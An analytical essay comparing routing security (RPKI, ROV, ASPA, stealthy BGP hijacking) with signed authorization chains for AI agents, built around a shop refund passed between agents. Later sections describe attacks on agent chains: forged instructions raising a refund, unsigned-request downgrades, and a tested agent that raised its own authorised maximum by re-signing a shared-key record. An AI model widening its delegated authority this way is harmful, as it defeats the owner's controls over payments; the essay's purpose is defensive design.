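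F's call may also reach the tool just as Alice cancels. Bucci and Lu consider this race unavoidable and want organisations to decide beforehand whether an action in progress may finish. For a refund, the shop could check for cancellation immediately before it sends the payment. If Alice cancels after that check, the shop would treat the refund as money to recover. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the money moved, Reece would have the shop find out what happened to the first attempt rather than try again with the same approval, which could pay the customer twice.

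### What a chain reveals about a person

The evidence that lets a service trace an instruction to Alice also reveals information about her. Flanagan (2026) raised this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after several groups at a November IETF meeting discussed how to identify agents. She is concerned that different services could use the identifiers in these chains to link one person's activities.

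Web tracking already does something similar, but a grant can reveal more than a list of visited pages. Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline's website would normally receive only a search for a flight, whereas an agent's instructions could include the medical condition, the budget and the secret interview.

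Checking authority can also reduce people's privacy. If R's company asked the shop's server about every request, the shop would learn when and where its agents used each grant. Reece gives this as one reason to avoid such queries. Stored revocation lists protect privacy better, but cancellations take effect more slowly.

### Authority without a name

Flanagan points out that a service can often verify that an agent has authority without identifying who granted it. The RPKI similarly verifies authority over addresses without identifying the holder, although anyone can usually look up who runs a network.

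The shop could do the same for Alice. R does not need her staff number or her $200 limit to look up an order. The shop could sign a separate grant for R that has a random number in place of her name and lets whoever holds a particular key read order 4417 until 16:00. The shop would keep a private record of which number belonged to whom. If something went wrong, R's company could give the shop the number, and the shop could identify Alice.

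The number has to be different for each grant, because a permanent one would let companies link Alice's activities just as her name would. P's key creates the same risk if P works only for Alice and uses the same key everywhere, because two companies can compare keys and discover that they dealt with the same person's agent. To prevent this, P would need a new key for each task, and the shop would have to certify each one.

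Keeping the person anonymous can conflict with other checks. Reece wants services to confirm that no agent has changed the person behind a request, and to consider what that person is entitled to as well as what the agent may do. A random number signed by the shop is enough for the first check. For the second, the shop would have to include the relevant entitlement in the grant, because R's company could not look up an anonymous person's rights.

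A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could hide more. Alice's phone could prove that one of the shop's authorised employees had approved the refund without revealing which one, even to the shop. The shop probably wouldn't want that, because it needs to know who approves its payments.

Such a proof is more useful to Flanagan's traveller. Random numbers alone would keep the airline and the hotel from matching their records, but a platform that issued all the traveller's grants would still know about the illness, the interview and the wish to keep both from an employer.

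## Why checking spreads more slowly than signing

Signed authority has no effect until someone checks it. Madory (2024) points out in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that the false ROAs at Orange España took routes offline only because so many networks reject invalid routes. About two-thirds of routes now have a ROA, but few networks do this checking themselves. Checking has spread more slowly than signing because it is done by other networks, not by the holder of the addresses.

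### Twelve years to a majority

The IETF standardised the RPKI in 2012. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) reports that ROAs were still uncommon in 2019 and that the share of address space they cover has since grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Madory used figures from NIST's RPKI Monitor to report on 1 May 2024 that most IPv4 routes had ROAs for the first time. IPv6 had passed that point in late 2023. Signing was further along when measured by traffic, 70.3% of which went to valid routes, because large content companies and consumer internet providers had signed early.

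Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives the latest figures, using data from the carrier Hurricane Electric. On 29 June 2026, a record 67.43% of routes (1,065,730 of 1,580,470) had a ROA. By 26 July the share had fallen to 67.16% because the total number of routes had grown faster than the number with ROAs. The share was 65.58% for IPv4 and 73.52% for IPv6.

The signed provider lists that can expose route leaks, called ASPA, are much newer. APNIC (2026) counted 87 networks with a list at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. By late July 2026, 2,229 networks had one, or 2.54% of the AS numbers in use.

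### How researchers find out who checks

ROAs are public, so anyone can count them. A router drops an invalid route without telling anyone, and researchers have to infer it from outside. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *RoVista*, used a quirk of some older operating systems, which number every packet they send from a single counter. The test needs two machines, A in the network under study and B at an address inside an invalid prefix:

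1. The researchers contact A and note its counter.
2. They send B a burst of connection requests with A's address forged as the sender.
3. B replies to A. Since A never asked for a connection, it sends back rejections, which raise its counter.
4. If A's network has a route to B, the rejections arrive and the exchange ends. If the network has no route because of ROV, B gets no answer and replies again a few seconds later, so A's counter jumps a second time.

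Li and colleagues repeated this with many pairs of machines over 20 months and covered more than 28,000 networks. They found that 12.3% were fully protected from invalid routes, 36.2% never performed ROV, and the rest were partially protected. The measurements ended in 2023, but Servillo and colleagues quoted both percentages in 2026 without a date, as did Ipregistry.

A network can also be fully protected without checking anything itself, if its only provider drops invalid routes. *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026), a newer project, tries to distinguish such networks from those that do their own checking. The researchers announced their own prefix and ran their own repository of ROAs, so that they could give one validation server a ROA that made the announcement invalid while every other server received one that made it valid. Networks that lost contact with the prefix at different moments were probably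 checking for themselves, each on its own schedule. When 94 networks lost contact at the same moment in a test of Comcast's server, the researchers concluded that Comcast was filtering for all of them.

Of the 21,827 networks in the newer study, 2,942 (13.5%) had protection and only 1,127 (5.2%) did their own checking. Chung also says that about 74% of the 5,000 largest networks do their own checking. That would be about 3,700 networks, which cannot be right if the total is 1,127. The broader finding, that small networks depend heavily on large ones, agrees with Madory's evidence.

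APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 26.6% of its vantage points supported ROV in February 2026. The share was 61.3% in ARIN's region, which is mostly North America, and 13.2% in APNIC's own. These studies used different methods and samples, so the rise from 12.3% to 13.5%, or to 26.6%, is not evidence of a trend.

Counting the networks that check routes also understates what checking has achieved, because one large carrier can stop a false route before it reaches thousands of other networks. Madory counted how many of a public archive's monitoring points received each invalid route. The average fell from 82.5 at the start of 2022 to 62.5 in April 2024. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that by 2026 invalid routes rarely reached more than a third of the internet.

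### Who pays and who gains in routing

A company can publish a ROA to protect its own addresses without changing its routers, and it benefits as soon as a few large carriers check routes. APNIC says operators sign first because the risk is low, the benefit is clear and the tools are mature.

Signing still carries risk. A company that signs for a large block before signing for the smaller blocks inside it can make its own customers' routes invalid. According to Kentik, North Korea has only four /24 routes, and a mistake in the ROA covering them caused a national outage. Gouda and colleagues found no standard procedure for planning ROAs, but they estimated that holders could cover 47% of unsigned IPv4 prefixes and 71% of unsigned IPv6 prefixes with little technical effort.

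Checking routes takes more work than signing them. A network that checks has to run validation software, or depend on someone else's, and configure its routers to act on the results. Good practice is to use several validation servers in case one fails, but Chung found that 52% of the networks relied on only one. The network also gets the complaints if it drops a legitimate route, because its customers can't reach a website that still works for their neighbours.

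When a network checks routes, its own customers benefit because their traffic no longer ends up with an impostor, a point Madory stresses when he urges operators to check. But much of the benefit goes to the holder of the addresses and to other networks further along, which contribute nothing to the checking. Servillo and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem, in which each network bears the burden of its own checking while the benefits are shared.

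The conflict is sharpest over routes from a network's own customers. Li and colleagues found networks that checked routes from elsewhere but still accepted invalid ones from customers, because they could lose business by rejecting them. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that many networks either do not fully deploy ROV or pass on customers' illegitimate routes, even though an industry code calls for operators to check at least their customers' announcements.

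### Invalid routes that are honest mistakes

Operators have good reason to worry about dropping legitimate routes. In *Right the Ship*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 17 months of routing data starting in July 2023 and found that about 5% of routes were invalid each day, more than 66,000 in all. They judged at least 91% of these harmless.

They looked for signs that an invalid route had an innocent explanation. For example, the AS announcing the prefix might belong to the same organisation as the AS named in the ROA, or the authorised AS might be passing the route on. The usual causes were a maximum length that did not match the company's announcements, addresses that had moved between business partners without a new ROA, and networks that re-announced a route as their own. Most invalid routes also lasted far longer than a typical hijack. Of those present on 1 October 2023, 99.17%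 stayed for more than three weeks.

Chen and colleagues then worked out what would have happened to that day's invalid routes if every network had rejected them:

| Effect of rejecting the route | Share of invalid routes |
|---|---|
| Traffic still arrives by the same path, because the same network announces a larger valid block | 40.5% |
| Traffic can still arrive, but an alternative path disappears | 19.9% |
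| Some traffic goes to a different network | 7.9% |
| The addresses become unreachable | 31.7% |

"Harmless" is an inference from patterns like these, because nobody asked the thousands of operators what they intended. The count also depends on where researchers look. Madory found only 4,211 invalid routes in April 2024 after excluding those that fewer than ten monitoring points received, whereas Chen and colleagues drew on three public collections of routes. Many of their invalid routes may already reach only a small part of the internet, in which case one more network rejecting them would cause less disruption than the table suggests.

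Deciding whether to turn on checking is awkward for an operator because almost every route it drops will be the result of someone's mistake, and the hijack it hopes to stop may never come. These mistakes persist partly because many networks accept the affected routes. Once the large carriers reject a route, its owner soon has a reason to correct the ROA.

### ARIN's terms

Checking can also carry legal risk. To use ROAs from ARIN, the North American registry, a network has to accept a long Relying Party Agreement with a strong indemnity clause, which protects ARIN if someone sues over the effects of the data it publishes. Some providers refuse these terms and so do without ARIN's ROAs.

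The effect is visible but small. Snijders announces two invalid routes for measurement, one with a ROA from ARIN and the other with a ROA from RIPE NCC. The route with the ARIN ROA spreads slightly further, and Madory thinks ARIN's agreement is the likely reason. If so, a North American company can sign everything correctly and still get a little less protection because of a contract between ARIN and other networks.

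### What sped RPKI up

The largest carriers made the greatest difference to checking. By April 2024, all but one of the carriers that pay nobody else for connection were rejecting invalid routes. Zayo, the latest to join them, began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in 2022, but this changed little because nearly all its large peers were already filtering. It did not start rejecting invalid routes from its customers until 1 April 2024. Madory does not explain the delay. A possible reason is that customers can take their business elsewhere.

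Registries made signing easier by offering hosted signing, in which the registry runs the certificate system and members create ROAs through their accounts without managing a signing key. Gouda and colleagues say better registry tools played a crucial part in the growth of signing. The number of ROAs rose by 23% in 2025, to 344,209. Hosted signing also introduced a weakness, as Orange España discovered, because a password was then enough to create ROAs.

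Some cloud companies now require customers to publish ROAs before using certain services. Governments have applied pressure too. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission moved to require internet providers to plan for more signing and checking. Servillo and colleagues also point to the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, though they say enforcement is uneven between countries.

Signing can spread quickly once a few organisations decide to do it, as happened in China. According to Kentik, the share of Chinese routes with ROAs rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026. The national registry's published authorisations went from 2,336 to 95,535, and China Mobile's backbone network alone accounted for 20,661 of the increase. Coverage in APNIC's whole region went from 55% to 77%. China's increase probably explains much of the global rise since February, when APNIC put the valid share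 of IPv4 routes at 60.3%. These figures don't measure whether Chinese networks have started checking other networks' routes.

### Who pays and who gains in an agent chain

The refund chain divides the work among more parties. In the table, the shop owns the refund tool and R's company is the outside agent firm.

| Party | What it pays for signing | What it pays for checking | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
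| Model developer | Adding signatures to its agent software and keeping keys away from the model | Little, unless it also runs tools | Customers' confidence, and fewer incidents linked to its model |
| Tool owner | Issuing grants for its staff | Running the enforcement point and dealing with wrongly refused calls | It avoids paying false refunds |
| Outside agent firm | Managing keys, signing handovers and keeping records | Confirming that a request really comes from the shop | Evidence of what it sent, which could also prove it was at fault |
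| User | Time spent approving grants | Delays when a tool refuses or asks again | Agents cannot use her authority for something she never approved |

The shop has a better reason to check than most networks do. It pays for the enforcement point, but it would also lose the $2,000, so checking is in its own interest. The same should be true for owners of tools that give access to payroll, payments and a company's own databases, so I expect them to be the first to check.

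A service has less incentive to check when someone else bears the loss. If an agent leaks a customer's medical details through an email service, the customer suffers but the email service may not. Signing has a similar problem. R's company would pay to manage keys and records, but the shop would get most of the benefit, so the shop will probably have to require signed handovers in the contract.

Strict checking can also drive away business. Suppose an airline accepts bookings only from agents that carry a signed grant, but most shoppers' agents don't have one. A rival that doesn't require a grant will sell those tickets. An internet carrier has the same problem when one of its own customers sends it an invalid route, because rejecting the route means turning away a paying customer.

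Honest mistakes will be common here too. A job may take longer than Alice expected and outlast its grant, or R's company may change its key without telling the shop. Agents can also narrow a grant too far, as they did in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

APNIC advises network operators to start by only monitoring invalid routes, then block some of them, and finally block them all. The shop could likewise spend a month recording which refunds it would have refused, and fix the causes before it starts refusing them. The check wouldn't stop any refunds during that month, so the shop would want to block large refunds that fail it from the start.

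### Where the standards stand

No agreed standard yet covers the whole path from Alice's approval to F's call. AgentROA, HDP and Trujillo's certificate scheme all began as individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF. Each version of a draft expires after at most six months. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) offers another scheme, and its current version expires on 15 December 2026. There are enough proposals that one draft submitted to the IETF exists mainly to help reviewers compare them. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), also an IETF draft, describes the problem of delegation between organisations and deliberately proposes no solution.

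Working groups, which turn drafts into standards, have moved cautiously. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session towards forming a new group, which would define a common format for audit records and a way to carry their context from one service to the next (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Thomas Fossati objected on a mailing list that there was "quite a lot of overlap" with existing groups, including the one responsible for OAuth (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026).

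The IETF declined the request on 6 July but gave the proposal a session at its San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions, and its longest slot, 30 minutes, was for discussing what a group should cover. An earlier session, in Vienna in July, considered a group for agent communication protocols. Its draft minutes, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), record non-binding shows of hands.

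The OAuth group has also been asking whether its older assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes a series of meetings on this question in September, with more planned for October, and cautions that a proposal under discussion is not an accepted standard. The number of bodies involved may be less of a problem than it seems. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Flanagan found less direct duplication between the IETF and the web standards body W3C than one might expect.

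NIST began by asking which standards already serve agents and how they might need to change, in a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes, although later stages may. For now, it could help the shop manage P, but not a records agent that P found that morning.

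NIST has since begun a series of posts on the subject. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher and Galluzzo, 2026), appeared on 27 August and argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October.

### Whether existing identity standards are enough

Much of what agents need already exists. Token exchange, which can name both Alice and the agent acting for her, has been a stable standard since January 2020, yet Darinor reports that most agent systems still do not use it. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), lets a program ask for detailed permissions. id4all's *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* gives the example of permission to read certain customers' purchases from one quarter, for one purpose and for four hours, with no further delegation. RAR could also express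 permission to refund up to $200 on order 4417.

On this view, companies should first use the tools they have. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* says NIST's August post ends with similar advice: compare current identity systems with current standards, because agents will quickly make existing holes worse. Shared passwords and permanent keys were already a problem before anyone connected them to a language model.

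Kühlewind argues that new work is needed because existing tools each record one part of what happened. A log may show F's call and a token may show F's permission, but services have no common way to connect these with Alice's intention and the handovers in between. In reply to the AUDIT proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one hop uses a cookie or an API key (a fixed secret that identifies a program) instead of OAuth. Such a hop may carry no record of the person behind the request.

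Agents also expose an ambiguity in OAuth. At the November meeting, Flanagan heard engineers discuss whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters when P creates ten identical sub-agents and only one has permission to handle order 4417.

The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agent systems need detailed information from an identity layer that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". This complaint is as much about adoption as design, and a new standard would be adopted just as slowly. For a chain inside one company, the existing standards look sufficient for most purposes, and the company's main task is to use them. They are much less complete once R's company joins the chain, because the shop cannot choose that company's login system or decide what its logs contain.

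### Whether a few platforms could move faster

A handful of companies supply most of the leading models, and many developers use the same protocols and software kits. If those suppliers made signing the default, developers would get it with an ordinary update. Evidence from routing is somewhat encouraging. Gouda and colleagues calculated that ten organisations could raise global ROA coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6, and China's carriers then extended coverage to most of the country in under four months.

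A protocol such as MCP can set a new requirement for many servers at once. According to id4all, the authorisation section of MCP's November 2025 specification requires OAuth 2.1, a newer version of the framework. But the owners of thousands of servers still have to implement it, and many of the servers in the survey that Dantuluri and Sundi cite had no authentication at all.

Checking is harder to centralise than signing. A carrier that drops a false route protects every network that depends on it, because the route never reaches them. A model developer is not positioned to block requests before they reach the shop's refund tool, and it does not know what Alice may approve. A payments company that processes refunds for thousands of shops has a role more like the carrier's. It could check each shop's grants before moving any money, so a small shop would not have to build its own enforcement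 point.

That company would still face Zayo's problem with its customers. A shop whose legitimate refunds keep failing might move to a processor that checks less, particularly if the shop rather than the processor pays for false refunds. Large processors could avoid this by starting to check at the same time, or a card network could require them all to check. Without such a rule, the platforms could soon give most agents signed grants while many of the tools those agents call still have no program that reads the grants.

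## What goes wrong when only some participants check

The shop in the refund example could check every request it receives and still have trouble, because it deals with companies that neither sign nor check. The argument that partial adoption leaves gaps even for those who have adopted rests on three premises:

- While many honest parties do not sign, services have to accept unsigned claims.
- A party that checks can suffer harm through one that does not, and see nothing wrong.
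- Attackers move to whatever nobody checks.

Most of the evidence for these premises comes from routing, and it carries over to agents only in part.

### Accepting or refusing unsigned requests

A network that starts checking signed paths cannot reject all unsigned ones without losing contact with every part of the internet that has not adopted signing (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013, *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*). Services that take requests from agents are in a similar position because, according to *AIP*, when one agent delegates to another, usually nothing verifies the first agent's authority, limits the second agent's authority or records the delegation.

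Suppose R's company has added its fraud-checking agent, so the refund takes four hops: Alice to P, P to R, R to the fraud checker, and the fraud checker to F. Each hop supports signing with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that an honest chain reaches the tool with every signature is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A strict tool would therefore reject 59% of honest refund requests. A lenient tool would accept them, but an attacker who cannot forge a signature could then omit it, and the request would look like an honest one with a missing signature.

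At this stage, a missing signature is very weak evidence that a request is false. Suppose one request in 1,000 is false and every false request lacks a signature. The last column shows how many genuine requests a strict tool would refuse for each false one it stopped.

| Chance that a hop supports signing | Honest chains that arrive complete | Honest requests refused per false one |
|---|---|---|
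| 80% | 41% | 590 |
| 90% | 66% | 344 |
| 95% | 81% | 185 |
| 99% | 96% | 39 |

For unsigned requests, the tool could pay small refunds and ask Alice about large ones, although an attacker could then send many small requests. The shop could also shorten the chain by having P delegate the refund directly to F. With two hops, 64% of honest chains arrive complete. If the shop runs both agents, it can make sure both sign, and the tool can refuse everything else.

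So the first premise is weak for a refund tool with a few known callers. It is much stronger for an airline that wants bookings from any shopper's agent, because the airline cannot choose which software its customers use.

### When one platform does most of the signing

The 41% figure assumes that adoption is scattered at random. If one platform runs 80% of all agents, signs every handover and never passes work outside, 80% of chains arrive with every signature and the other 20% have none.

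Real chains would probably cross the boundary sometimes. Suppose platform agents pass 5% of their work to outsiders, and outsiders send back enough that each hop still has an 80% chance of signing. About 69% of four-hop chains would then stay on the platform throughout, which is well above 41% even though overall adoption is the same.

A strict tool becomes practical much sooner for the platform's own customers, but it rejects nearly all requests from everyone else, even honest ones. Alice's refund would also fail if P and F were on the platform but R was not.

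Lychev and colleagues suggest a similar approach for routing, in which "islands" of networks agree to put signed routes first when they send traffic to each other. They expect it to be difficult to do this without disrupting existing business arrangements.

### How a network that checks can still lose traffic

A network can reject a false route and still have its traffic delivered to the impostor. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, which they presented in February 2026, call this stealthy hijacking. This is a simplified version of their diagram, with the hosting company (AS 64500) as the target and AS 64510 as the hijacker:

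```
A ------- B ------- C ------- AS 64500, announces 198.51.100.0/22
       (checks)     |
                    +-------- AS 64510, announces 198.51.100.0/24
```

The hosting company has a ROA, so the /24 is invalid. The hijack then works like this:

1. B checks the /24 against the ROA and drops it. B therefore never passes it to A.
2. C does not check. It accepts both routes and uses the /24 for those 256 addresses, because the block is smaller.
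3. A sends data to 198.51.100.10. A and B know only the genuine /22, which leads through C, so B hands the data to C.
4. C sends the data to AS 64510.

The routing tables at A and B contain nothing false. Their operators would learn of the hijack only if somebody told them or they traced the path the data actually takes.

*Risk of Stealthy BGP Hijacking under Incomplete Adoption of Route Origin Validation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes a real case. SingNet, a provider in Singapore, holds 203.127.0.0/16. A Philippine network, Innove Communications, announced part of that block, 203.127.225.0/24, without authorisation. SEACOM (AS 37100) checks routes and dropped the /24, but its traffic passed through TI Sparkle (AS 6762), which accepted it. On 10 February 2025, the researchers looked up both prefixes on SEACOM's public query server, which returned the genuine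 /16 and no route for the /24. However, a trace to an address in the /24 ended at Innove.

This was probably a mistake rather than an attack, since SingTel, which operates SingNet, is also the main shareholder of Innove's parent company. Chen and colleagues first saw the false route in October 2023 and last saw it in April 2025, according to their conference slides.

### What the researchers observed in 2025

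To find more cases, Chen and colleagues compared daily copies of routing tables from more than 370 vantage points for two months from 1 January 2025. They looked for pairs of routes in which one network had only the genuine route while another on its path had the false one. They kept a case only if the RPKI, the address registries' ownership records and a routing registry all contradicted the false origin.

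This produced 1,394 potential incidents, or 110 after removing repeats of the same incident on different days. The researchers linked 67 of those to poor operating practice, such as leasing out addresses without updating the records. They found no such explanation for the other 43 and treated them as riskier, though they could not establish anyone's intent. In 22 of the 110 incidents, the researchers saw the false route directly from a vantage point on the path. For the rest, they inferred the diversion from fragments of other networks' routes.

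The true number could be higher, because more than 40% of the incidents were visible from only one vantage point, and removing 20 vantage points at random hid an average of 22% of the incidents.

### The SHAMAN model and the 14.1% figure

Because the observations depended so much on where the researchers looked, they also built a model of the whole internet, called SHAMAN. It works in three stages:

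1. It builds a map of 77,600 networks and their business relationships as of 1 March 2025. It marks 7,275 of them as checking routes, based on three measurement projects.
2. It works out how announcements spread. Genuine ones can cross the whole map, while false ones cannot pass through the marked networks.
3. It goes through the combinations of a victim that sends traffic, a target that holds the addresses and a hijacker. It counts a stealthy hijack if the victim has no route to the hijacker but a network on its path to the target does.

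The model generated 8.3 billion routes. The chance of a stealthy hijack was 14.1% when the hijacker announced a smaller block than the target's, and 0.2% when it announced exactly the same block.

The 14.1% is the chance that a hijacking attempt succeeds unseen when the victim, target and hijacker are picked at random, with a tiny network counting as much as a large carrier. It does not measure the share of internet traffic that hijackers divert or how often anyone tries.

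The figure makes sense only alongside the results for hijacks that the victim can see, which Chen and colleagues present in their slides. The totals here include both those hijacks and the ones the victim can't see.

| Outcome when a hijacker announces a smaller block | No network checks | Checking as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack succeeds and the victim has the false route | 98.6% | 41.9% |
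| Hijack succeeds and the victim does not have it | 0% | 14.1% |
| All successful hijacks | 98.6% | 56.0% |

Partial checking therefore prevented many hijacks but made some of the remaining ones harder to see. Chen and colleagues state that any such hijack would also have been possible without ROV, because removing the checks only helps the false route spread. They call the loss of visibility a by-product of partial deployment, not a flaw in ROV. When they say the risk rises "from 0" to 14.1%, they mean the risk of a hijack that the victim cannot see in its own table. Without checking, every victim would have had the false route in its table, so it would still have lost its traffic but could have found out why.

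The estimate depends on knowing who checks. Most of the 7,275 marks come from RoVista's measurements, which can include networks that do no checking of their own, so SHAMAN may mark too many networks as checking. When the researchers tested the model on 318 of their most reliable observed incidents, it identified 95.9% as possible. That set contained no negative cases, so the test doesn't measure how often the model predicts a hijack that could not happen.

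### Why more checking should help

The combined risk of stealthy hijacking rose from 10.5% in October 2023, when the researchers counted 778 checking networks, to 14.5% in March 2025. When they simulated further adoption, the risk fell to 10.1% with another 10% of networks checking, and was close to zero once more than 40% checked. The risk is predicted to fall because, as more networks check, fewer are left in C's position.

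Under a proposal called ROV++, B would drop the false route and also look for another path that avoids the networks seen in the false announcement. If there were none, B would discard traffic for the hijacked addresses. In the comments on APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025), Chen agrees that discarding the traffic would prevent the hijack, but says operators generally consider this too aggressive. Doing so cuts customers off from the addresses, and an attacker could use it to cause outages.

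ROV++ also has a blind spot when A uses it but B performs only ordinary ROV, because B drops the false route before A can react to it. The researchers therefore want networks that check routes to publish summaries of the ones they drop, so that A could learn that C might be diverting its traffic.

### P checks and R does not

An agent can end up in A's position. Suppose someone sends both P and R a forged message that appears to come from the shop and raises the refund on order 4417 to $2,000. A gateway in front of P rejects the message because it has no valid signature, so P never sees it. P hands the genuine $200 job to R, which has accepted the forgery and asks F for $2,000. P's records contain Alice's grant and a signed handover to R, and nothing in them looks wrong.

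The gateway was right to reject the message, but doing so silently would be a mistake, because the message was the shop's best warning that someone was forging instructions about this order. The shop should keep a record of rejected messages and alert R's company, much as a network could publish the routes it drops.

The comparison is imperfect. C diverts the data because its router always follows the smaller block, whereas R's model might flag a sudden change from $200 to $2,000. P can also ask R for a signed copy of the instruction it sent to F, but B has no routine way to make C prove where it sent the data. Nobody has measured how often agents mislead each other like this, so the 14.1% has no counterpart for agents.

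### Attackers who avoid the signatures

An attacker can try to get around a signature scheme by sending something unsigned. Lychev and colleagues studied this for BGPsec and similar schemes on a 2012 map of 39,056 networks, assuming that ROV already worked everywhere. The attacker falsely claims a direct connection to the target and announces the path without signatures, so no network can prove it false.

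The outcome depends on how much weight a network gives to signatures. Operators normally rank routes first by cost, preferring routes through customers to routes through providers, and then by length. A network that supports signing has to fit signatures into this order, and 71 of 100 operators surveyed said where they would put them. With ROV alone, at least 60% of networks on average kept the genuine route during an attack. The last column gives the highest average that any pattern of adoption could reach.

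| Where the network ranks signed routes | Operators choosing this | Networks keeping the genuine route, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Above cost and length | 10 | About 100% |
| Below cost but above length | 20 | 89% |
| Below both | 41 | 75% |

The most popular choice therefore adds at most 15 percentage points, no matter who adopts signing. In one example, the web-hosting company AS 21740 has a signed route directly to its provider, the carrier Level 3. An attacker then announces a false, unsigned route that reaches the company through a peer. The company switches to it because peers cost less than providers, even though its signed route still works. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack.

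Such attacks made the largest networks poor early adopters. When all 13 of the largest carriers and the small networks they serve signed their routes, about 20% of the internet took part, but the average benefit to those networks was below 0.2 percentage points if they put cost ahead of signatures when choosing routes. Most other networks reach the largest carriers through providers, so a false route through a peer or a customer looks cheaper.

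Adoption by one network could even harm another. A Polish provider, AS 52142, avoided one simulated attack until its upstream provider began to prefer signed routes. The upstream provider switched to a longer signed route, which made the attacker's path the shorter one for AS 52142. Cases like this were rare, and more networks gained protection from their neighbours' adoption than lost it.

If networks rank signatures first when choosing routes, downgrades largely disappear. When half of all networks took part, this policy protected 24 percentage points more networks than ROV alone. But few operators said they would choose it, because it can mean giving up revenue.

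A service that accepts either a signed grant or an ordinary instruction invites the same downgrade. If a plain message worked as well, an attacker who wants $2,000 would send one rather than try to break the signature on Alice's grant. But the refund tool gives up less than a router does by putting signatures first, because it only has to refuse some refunds, while a router may have to pass over its cheapest route.

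### How the best attack changes as ASPA spreads

The results for ASPA, in which networks sign lists of their providers, are more encouraging. *Securing BGP ASAP*, by Furuness, Morris and colleagues, compares two attacks using simulations from 2025, run on a map of the internet from April 2024. In a forged-origin hijack, the attacker puts the rightful origin's number directly behind its own, as in the Celer Bridge theft. In the other attack, the attacker uses the shortest false path that the published lists do not contradict.

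Suppose AS 64510 attacks the hosting company (AS 64500), which has listed AS 64501 as its only provider. A network that checks would reject the path "64510 64500" if it received it from a customer, because AS 64510 is not on the list. But if AS 64501 has published no list, the attacker can announce "64510 64501 64500", and the network can't prove that path false. If AS 64501 publishes a list too, the attacker has to add another network to the path.

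Until adoption approaches 20%, the attacker does better with the simple forgery, because few networks reject it and its shorter path attracts more traffic. Beyond that point, the forgery with the longer path works better, and by 50% its advantage is large.

Attackers do adapt, but each extra network they add makes the path longer and less attractive. For an attacker without customers of its own, success falls towards zero as adoption approaches 100%. The third premise is therefore true in a limited sense, since attackers can move to what nobody checks but may gain less from it.

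Furuness and colleagues also found that ASPA reduced attacks even when none of the largest carriers took part, contrary to two earlier studies. In one of those studies, only the victim published a list, so the networks in between had little to check. ASPA helped very little when the only adopters were networks without customers, at the edge of the internet. Those networks usually receive false routes from their own providers, and ASPA is weak against routes that come from a provider.

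Some of the assumptions favour ASPA. In these simulations every network performs ROV, the victim has always published its list, and each adopter both signs and checks. Furuness and colleagues also placed attackers at random, but they acknowledge that a real attacker could look for a provider that does not filter and become its customer.

These studies show which attacks would work best but don't measure what attackers do. The Celer Bridge theft shows that at least one attacker found a way around ROV by 2022. An attacker who targets agents could likewise look for a company that doesn't check, particularly if P picks its suppliers from a public list.

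### What a refund tool can do that a router cannot

B checks an announcement before accepting it, but the harm happens later, when B hands its traffic to C. Even a perfect check at B would not control where C sends that traffic.

The refund tool checks the call just before money would move. If it compares the call with Alice's grant and verifies every handover, it won't pay out $2,000 because R was careless. AgentCap's gateway works this way. Suresh and Gao also require an explicit rule before one type of agent may delegate to another. The shop could therefore let records agents pass work to refund agents but not to outside shopping agents.

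A November 2026 test shows how much depends on the keys. For *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a medical reimbursement system in which a client's request passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The insurer's agent separately checks who sent the current request and what authority the request inherited from earlier in the chain, and refuses it if any required check fails.

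The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including changed amounts, replayed requests and a false sender. The exception came in a test of the path check alone, in which the researchers expanded the hospital's authority to include approving reimbursements. The check accepted the change because it compared only the names and order of the agents. An outsider would have needed the key that protects the record of authority to use this gap against the full system.

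The hospital's agent did have that key. In a separate experiment, it raised the authorised maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the protective code and signed its own request as usual, and every check passed. All the agents that created or checked the record shared one secret key, so any of them could rewrite it. Macaroons have the same weakness.

The refund tool avoids this if the shop signs Alice's grant with a private key that R does not have. Checking the whole chain protects the tool only if the grant is signed this way and the tool also checks that no handover widened the authority.

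Speed is not a serious obstacle. Donno and colleagues ran all the security checks on one computer, with no network delays, and measured a median total of 5.11 milliseconds. The test used invented data and a fixed chain of four parties, so it does not cover agents that choose their partners as they work.

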